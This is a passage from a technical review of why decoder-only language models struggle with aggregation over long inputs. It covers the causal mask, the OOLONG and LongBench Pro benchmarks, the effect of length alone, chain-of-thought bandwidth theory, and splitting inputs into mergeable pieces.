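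Putting the question last should matter little for counting questions. The instructions come first, so the model can label each review as it processes it, and a tally for each label is enough to answer any question about the totals. For user questions, a prompt with 50 users and two labels requires a summary with 100 tallies to cover any question about a single user, but one or two would be enough if the question came first. Timeline questions need tallies for every month, or even for every date.

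The causal mask should therefore make timeline and user questions harder relative to counting questions. Timeline questions were the hardest, but they also require comparing dates and often take more steps, so they might be hardest for a bidirectional network too. Supplying the labels does not settle whether the mask is the cause, because it removes only the labeling, which a decoder-only model can do before it reaches the question. The model must still select the relevant lines, which the mask does affect.

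OOLONG measures how badly models fail at aggregation, but it does not show whether the causal mask is responsible. It has no version that puts the question before the input, and it does not compare a model with the same network without a mask. Many of the models it tests also reason before they answer, which lets them go back to any line after reading the question.

Moving the question to the beginning would be an easy test, although each question would then need its own pass over the prompt. The result is hard to predict because the bandwidth arguments imply that scores should rise, but the models Ok and Lee tested on reading questions did worse with the question first. Putting the question in both places would let the model use it while processing the lines and still end the prompt in the familiar way.

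### Retrieval and aggregation in LongBench Pro

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on real documents in English and Chinese, such as news, laws, medical texts and code. Its 1,500 questions cover 11 types of task, and the documents are 8,000 to 256,000 tokens long. Five models drafted the questions and answers, and experts checked them and selected the most suitable. In a sample of 300 of these answers, 97.3% were entirely correct.

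The models averaged above 80 on retrieving and ranking passages, but 57.72 on aggregation, which included calculating the share of documents in each category and ranking words by frequency. The gap is partly due to the scoring. The retrieval score gives partial credit for a roughly correct ranking, whereas questions about shares require the exact answer. In tasks that score the order of items, random guessing would get about half the pairs right.

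A task's rank also doesn't depend only on how much of the document it requires. Models averaged above 80 on putting events or arguments in order, although half of those questions involve the whole text, and below 55 on factual questions, although half of those involve only a short passage.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also classified every task by whether it requires information from across the document or from one part of it. All the models they compared scored lower on the tasks that require the whole document, by 7.32 to 10.84 points. This comparison covers more tasks, so it is less sensitive to any single scoring method, but the two groups still contain different questions.

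Length had less effect here than in OOLONG, at least on the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.50 on documents of 8,000 tokens and 71.77 on those of 256,000. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions about whole novels and found that most struggled with the length, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception.

On OOLONG's synthetic questions, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 88.13 at 8,000 tokens to 25.06 at 128,000. Much of that drop came from unfinished answers. Another likely reason is that every added line in OOLONG can change the count, whereas a longer LongBench Pro document does not necessarily contain more facts needed for the answer.

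### The effect of length alone

Scores on the two parts of OOLONG suggest that length itself could also cause some of the decline. GPT-5 scored similarly on both parts, even though nearly every line matters in the synthetic prompts and the transcripts contain a lot of irrelevant talk. It scored 61.24 on synthetic prompts of 64,000 tokens and 58.74 on transcripts of 55,000 tokens. At about 120,000 tokens, it scored around 46 on both. The transcripts are also harder to interpret, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

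In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested the effect of length separately. They took problems that models can usually solve in a short prompt and inserted filler between the information needed to solve each problem and the question. The problems included grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and a simple task that lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

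They first checked whether the models could still find the information by asking them to recite it word for word. With filler from a collection of essays, Llama 3.1 8B recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions when the prompt had 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those questions still fell by 24.2%. Evidently, a model that can copy a passage from a long prompt may still use it less well than it would in a short one.

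The filler essays could have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama and Mistral 7B still did worse on every task. In the strictest version, the researchers kept the filler in the prompt but blocked all attention to it. The models then attended to the same tokens as in the short prompt, and only the distance between the information and the question differed. The table shows accuracy in percent with no filler and with 30,000 blocked tokens.

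| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: no filler | 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral 7B: no filler | 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

By elimination, these drops come from the way the models represent distance. The causal mask can't cause them, because the information precedes the question with or without filler. A shortage of bandwidth can't either, because the blocked tokens add nothing that later positions need to take in. Du and colleagues connect the drops to a bias toward certain positions that arises in training. A bidirectional network with the same positional encoding and training could have the same problem.

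Du and colleagues also placed the blank spaces before the information, which kept it as close to the question as in the short prompt. With 30,000 blanks, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so distance from the question can't explain these drops. The blanks could take up some of the attention, which would be a form of the dilution that Barbero and colleagues describe.

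Larger models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on mathematics, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, and it still got every sum right. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on mathematics. Claude's published figures for the sums and the programming problems are identical, which suggests a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the blocked-attention version on any of these three models.

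In OOLONG, longer prompts always contain more lines, so the effect of length is mixed with the effect of having more to combine. Padding an 8,000-token prompt with blanks to 128,000 tokens would isolate the effect of length.

Du and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by having the model recite the relevant information, then answer from a new prompt containing only that information and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on the relevant information being much shorter than the prompt. For a counting question in OOLONG, a model would have to recite every line, so the new prompt would be as long as the old one.

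## Chain of thought as a way around the limit

A decoder-only model never revises the states it computed while processing a prompt, but it can write more text after the prompt. Each token it writes can draw on the whole input and starts a new forward pass, which can build on the results of earlier passes. Written steps can therefore ease the limits of direction, depth and capacity together, but they require many more forward passes.

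### What a written token adds

Writing out steps helps with the left-to-right limit because the model can apply each rule after reading all the premises, as with the shuffled prompt about A, B and C. The model could also copy the premises in a better order before using them. Each copied premise could then draw on all the original ones, like the second copy of a repeated prompt.

When a model writes out a proof, it still has to search the premises in the order the user gave them to choose each step. This may be why changing the order of the premises still made written proofs less accurate in tests by Chen, Chi and colleagues.

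Within one forward pass, a result from the top layer can't feed into the bottom layer at any position. Writing a token gets around this limit on depth, because the model turns its top-layer state into a token and the next pass starts from that token at layer 1. A 96-layer network that writes 100 tokens can do up to 9,600 layers of work in sequence.

However, a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits from one pass to the next. Later positions can also use the hidden states that produced the token, but each layer can only use states from lower layers. A result computed in the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer of the next pass only within the token's 17 bits.

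Chain of thought helps with capacity by splitting a task into steps that each need little information. The table gives one method for each of the three BAPO-hard problems, in which the information that later positions need grows with the input.

| Problem | What the model writes at each step | What it has to fetch | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Ones minus zeros so far | The next bit | One per bit |
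| REACHABILITY, if paths don't branch | The node it has reached | The link that leaves the last written node | One per link on the path |
| MATCH3 | The next number in the list and the partner it needs | That number, the target, and the partner if it occurs | One per number |

None of these steps needs more information when the list gets longer. Only the number of steps grows.

### Simulating any computer in small steps

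Schnabel and colleagues model chain of thought by applying the same BAPO repeatedly, appending each output token to the input until the BAPO outputs a "stop" token. They prove that with 2 bits of summary and 3 fetched tokens per step, a BAPO of this kind can solve any decidable yes-or-no problem (one that a computer can solve) on inputs up to a chosen length.

In their proof, the BAPO simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells, a head positioned at one cell, and a state from a fixed list. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, changes its state and moves one cell left or right. After every step, the BAPO writes out the whole tape, with the state placed just before the cell under the head.

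For example, a machine can add 1 to the binary number 1011 by working from right to left. In state q, it changes a 1 to a 0 and moves left, and it changes a 0 to a 1 and stops. The written snapshots are:

- `1 0 1 q 1`
- `1 0 q 1 0`
- `1 q 0 0 0`

The machine then changes the 0 under the head to a 1 and stops with 1100. From one snapshot to the next, only the three tokens around the head can change, and the BAPO copies everything else. To write the next token, it needs four pieces of information about the previous snapshot:

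- the token at the same place,
- the token just before that place,
- the state, whose position shows where the head is,
- the symbol under the head.

The attention function $g$ can fetch the first three, which is why the attention bandwidth is 3. It can't find the symbol under the head, because it evaluates each token alone, without information about which 0 or 1 is next to the state. The prefix oracle $f$ can find that symbol because it processes the whole prefix together. Its two bits encode four cases: the symbol after the latest state is 0, the symbol is 1, the prefix ends right at a state, or the prefix contains no state. The suffix oracle $h$ then applies the machine's rule.

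Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that transformers with chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. The new result is that a small, constant bandwidth is enough.

Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge that the method writes far too many tokens to be practical. Simulating a machine with a tape of 1,000 cells for 100,000 steps would take about 100 million tokens. The snapshots also need a fixed length, because a BAPO can't pick out the most recent occurrence of a token and has to locate it by counting positions. A larger problem therefore needs a different BAPO, though with the same bandwidth. The theorem proves that a suitable procedure exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

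Shorter procedures exist for particular tasks, but Tomlinson and colleagues proved that with fixed bandwidth, MAJORITY, MATCH3 and REACHABILITY each need a number of chain-of-thought tokens that grows at least in proportion to the input's length.

### The length of a running tally

To decide whether ones are the majority in 10110010, a model can write the balance (ones minus zeros) after each bit: 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. The last balance is 0, so ones are not the majority. A single pass over a long string may have to tell nearly equal averages apart, but with a written tally the model only adds or subtracts 1 at each step.

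The same method works on OOLONG, the benchmark in which models answer questions about the labels of many short texts. Bertsch and colleagues aim to fill 95% of each prompt with these texts, whose average length, including date and user number, ranges from 39 tokens for a set of short questions to 376 for film reviews. A prompt of 128,000 tokens therefore holds about 3,100 of the short questions:

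$$\frac{0.95\times 128{,}000}{39}\approx 3{,}100$$

If the model writes a line for each question with its number, its label and the updated total for that label, such as "1843 location 412", the count takes about 19,000 tokens at roughly 6 tokens a line. If the model also copies each question before labeling it, the count becomes longer than the prompt. A prompt of the same length holds only about 320 film reviews, and counting those takes about 2,000 tokens.

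A long tally also has to be very reliable, since one wrong label or skipped line usually makes the total wrong. A model that makes a mistake on one line in a thousand has a 4% chance of tallying 3,100 lines without one. To have a 90% chance, it would need to make no more than about one mistake per 30,000 lines. Under OOLONG's scoring, a count that is off by three earns only 0.42.

The model must also keep track of which line it has reached. This should be easier than in Dai and Fan's test on identical items, because OOLONG's lines contain different texts, dates and user numbers.

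### Short and long reasoning on the hard problems

To test whether written steps help in practice, Schnabel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to think step by step in under 250 words before answering. Accuracy on the three hard problems improved modestly on small inputs but still fell substantially as the inputs grew.

The word limit can explain only part of this. A tally of 200 bits or a search for partners among 200 numbers would barely fit into 250 words. But even in the largest REACHABILITY test, a model could have followed a path to its end by writing about 100 node numbers. The models evidently didn't apply that method reliably. Schnabel and colleagues also suggest that the models may not have used good low-bandwidth procedures.

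Of two reasoning models tested without a word limit, OpenAI's o3 did extremely well on the hard problems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well. Both often used thousands of reasoning tokens, and sometimes more than 10,000. For an input of 200 items, 10,000 tokens is 50 per item, far more than a tally needs. MATCH3 can need more tokens than a tally because 200 numbers form about 20,000 pairs, and a model may try many of them before it finds a match.

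The reasoning models in this comparison wrote much more, and their developers had presumably also trained them to use written steps well. Limiting o3 to 250 words would have helped to separate these effects.

Written steps had mixed effects on the other problems. They helped the larger models on DISJOINTNESS, which requires matching positions in two long strings, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained the most. They made little difference on two tasks that get harder as the number of possible items grows: finding the one item that occurs only once, and finding an item in one list that is missing from another. Schnabel and colleagues suspect this is related to the models' fixed vocabulary.

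### Whether written steps fix a bad passage order

To test whether written reasoning steps make up for putting the passage last, Ok and Lee added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts for their 21 decoder-only models. The average gap between passage-first and passage-last prompts fell from 14.72 to 7.47 points, and it shrank on all four tests. They argue that a model can compare the options with the passage again at each token it writes, whereas a model that answers with one letter has to make the comparison at a single position.

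In the scores behind this average, accuracy fell in both orders, from 69.3% to 58.1% with the passage first and from 54.5% to 50.6% with the passage last. The gap shrank only because the better order lost more.

Ok and Lee warn that the scores for direct answers and written reasoning aren't directly comparable. For direct answers, they chose the letter with the highest probability, which always gives a valid answer. For written reasoning, they had to extract the answer from free text, so a model could fail by never stating one. Their appendix gives a maximum of 16 output tokens for all experiments. If that limit applied here, it would have cut off nearly all the reasoning. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that written steps helped these models.

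The results for Gemini 3 Flash are much stronger because Ok and Lee extracted its answers from text in both conditions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Direct answer, passage first | Direct answer, passage last | Written steps, passage first | Written steps, passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 77.9 | 66.2 | 81.9 | 78.0 |
| SciQ | 98.8 | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| RACE-M | 89.5 | 73.9 | 96.4 | 94.9 |
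| RACE-H | 83.2 | 65.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 |
| Average | 87.4 | 75.5 | 92.9 | 90.9 |

With written steps, accuracy rose in both orders and the gap between them nearly closed. Gemini scored 72.9% without any passage. A late passage raised that by 18 points, twice the gain it gave for direct answers, and an early passage raised it by 20.

The gap may have narrowed partly because scores above 90% leave little room for one. This doesn't explain LogiQA, where the gap fell from 11.7 to 3.8 points although accuracy stayed around 80%.

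Prompt repetition also adds little when a model writes out its reasoning steps. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt. They observe that reasoning models often learn this habit through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers.

If so, these models have learned to work around the causal mask much as users do when they paste a prompt twice. Pasting is faster, because a model has to write its own copy one token at a time. Leviathan and colleagues suggest training reasoning models on repeated prompts, which might teach the models not to restate the prompt themselves.

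### What layers can replace

Vompa and Tammet compared direct answers with written proofs in the small networks they trained on if-then rules. The proofs started from the facts and applied one rule at a time until they reached the query or no rule could add anything new.

A network that answers directly has to fit the same chain into its layers. It could apply one rule per layer, so that a proof of depth 6 takes about 6 layers. Or it could combine rules before it uses any facts. From "if A then B" and "if B then C", it can derive "if A then C" in one layer, and the next layer can combine two such results. Each layer then doubles the number of steps a combined rule covers, but this works well only when each rule has a single condition, because with several conditions per rule the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially.

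The trained networks' results are consistent with this. The table shows the accuracy of direct answers at a proof depth of 5, averaged over three training runs. All these networks had a prefix mask and learned both to write proofs and to answer directly.

| Layers | Every rule has one condition | Every rule has three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% |

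Vompa and Tammet also measured the layer at which an 8-layer network's states first revealed the answer. The layer number grew roughly with the logarithm of the proof depth when each rule had one condition, and in proportion to the depth when each rule had three. They caution that the networks need not use a single method, and that neither method explains why matching written proofs on their harder test took so many layers.

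A network that writes out its proof needs more tokens for a longer proof, but no more layers. This explains why, on problems deeper than those in training, direct answers from even a 128-layer network didn't match written proofs.

Written steps also help in training. Vompa and Tammet cite a theoretical result that learning a strictly sequential task from answers alone can take exponentially many training steps, while written steps make it efficient. In their experiments, teaching 8-layer networks to write proofs as well as answer directly raised direct accuracy by an average of 18.9 points on problems within the training limits, so practice at writing proofs helped the networks do some of the same steps internally. Practice at direct answers did not improve the written proofs, whose accuracy changed by −0.8 points, well within the variation between configurations.

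### When the reasoning doesn't finish

Writing out steps should help on OOLONG, because most of its synthetic questions reduce to labeling and counting. But the benefit varies a lot between models. The table compares models trained to reason with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 64,000 tokens | Transcripts, 55,000 tokens |
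|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, instructions only | 42.3 | 21.1 | 31.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reasoning | 59.0 | 34.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 55.8 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 |

Reasoning helped Olmo on the synthetic questions and made no difference on the game transcripts. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B scored zero on the synthetic questions because it almost always used up its limit of 256,000 output tokens before answering. Bertsch and colleagues call this over-reasoning.

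DeepSeek-R1 has the same problem. It scored 47.9 on single transcripts, better than GPT-5-nano and o4-mini, but only 13.9 on synthetic prompts of 8,000 tokens, which is below the score for random guessing. Bertsch and colleagues had another model classify 2,400 of its reasoning texts on the synthetic questions, and checked a small subset by hand. Of the 2,400 texts, 56.3% gave no answer, 75.7% ended mid-sentence, and 26.6% included debate about whether the task was possible at that length.

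R1 seems to label every text before deciding which ones matter. This wastes tokens when a question concerns a single user, but it can't explain the low score on 8,000-token prompts. A prompt of that length holds at most about 200 texts, and simply counting them would take little more than 1,000 tokens. The failure looks more like the result of a poor reasoning method than of too few tokens to reason in.

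The Gemini models reach their output limits mainly on longer inputs. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64.0% of the synthetic questions because it reached the limit while reasoning, so it could have scored at most 36. These prompts took up only a quarter of the model's maximum input. Gemini 3 Pro reached the limit on 45% of the questions at this length but only 11.8% at 512,000 tokens, and Bertsch and colleagues don't know why.

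More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, even when a model finishes. For GPT-5-nano, a high reasoning setting raised scores on short synthetic prompts but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it did slightly worse than the low setting. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that extra effort encourages the model to list a label for every text, which it can do only while it has enough room.

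For prompts of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro made more mistakes when its reasoning was longer. Harder questions probably lead to both, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes more mistakes. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models should plan for their token limit, for example by double-checking less often and accepting a few more errors.

Barbero and colleagues argue that written steps don't prevent representational collapse either, because each written token is still computed from the state at the last position. To continue a tally through a long row of ones, the model needs distinguishable states for having reached the 300th and the 301st. If those states are nearly identical, it will skip or repeat some of the ones. Written steps help most when the items are distinct enough for the model to find the next one.

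### Splitting the input and combining the results

A program can also divide the work among many short prompts. For the 3,100 questions above, it could send 63 prompts of up to 50 questions each, ask for the labels, and count them in code. The prompts can run in parallel, and the code doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. Bertsch and colleagues agree that such a system could in theory solve OOLONG's synthetic questions. They kept the long prompts because people rarely divide up their requests to a chatbot.

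Splitting should help here because the models made most of their errors when selecting and counting the texts, which code can do exactly, and not when labeling them.

Splitting also removes much of the disadvantage of reading from left to right. The program can put the question in every prompt, before or after the texts, so the model doesn't have to prepare for every question a user might ask.

The results for each piece of the input must be mergeable, meaning that the results for two pieces are enough to work out the result for both together. Counts are mergeable, but majorities are not. For example, if three batches of nine reviews contain 5, 5 and 0 positive reviews, two batches have a positive majority, but only 10 of the 27 reviews are positive. A program that uses each prompt to find only the most common label in a batch would therefore get the wrong overall majority, while one that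 collects counts would get the right one.

| Question | What each piece should report | How the program combines the reports |
|---|---|---|
| How many reviews are positive? | A count | Adds them |
| Which user wrote the most reviews? | A count for every user | Adds them by user and finds the largest |
| What is the median rating? | A count for every rating | Adds them by rating and finds the middle |
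| Do two numbers and a target sum to zero? | All its numbers | Tests pairs across pieces |
| Does a path lead from one node to another? | Which nodes lead to which others within the piece | Joins the partial paths |

The first three reports stay short even for a long input, provided there are few users and ratings. The last two can be almost as long as the pieces. For those questions, the model is useful for turning text into data, and ordinary code can do the rest.

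A piece from the middle of a text can also need a longer summary than a prefix. For a regular language, the summary of a prefix is just the machine's current state. A prompt that contains only a middle piece doesn't include the state in which the machine starts that piece, so the summary has to give the end state for each of the $Q$ possible starting states. This takes up to $Q\log_2 Q$ bits, which for 10 states is 33 bits instead of 3.3. The program can avoid this by processing the pieces in order and passing the state along, but then the prompts can't run in parallel.

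Following a path can also take many rounds. If a program gives every prompt the current node and asks for the link that leaves it, a path of 99 links may take 99 rounds, unless several consecutive links are in the same piece. This is the same as the written procedure for REACHABILITY, but spread over separate prompts.

Natural text is harder to divide. In OOLONG's transcripts, players discuss one spell over many turns, return to it much later, or take back a roll of the dice. A cut can separate an event from its correction, so that the results from two prompts conflict. This may partly explain why GPT-5 did worse with a search tool, which returned individual utterances, than with the full transcript. Bertsch and colleagues suggest choosing where to cut based on the question.

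A recursive language model can divide the input itself, so a person doesn't have to design the division in advance. The input stays outside the prompt as data in a programming environment, and the model writes code that inspects parts of it and calls a model on them. No single prompt has to hold the whole input, but the model has to choose a division that suits the question. If it finds the majority in each piece instead of the counts, the combined answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact.
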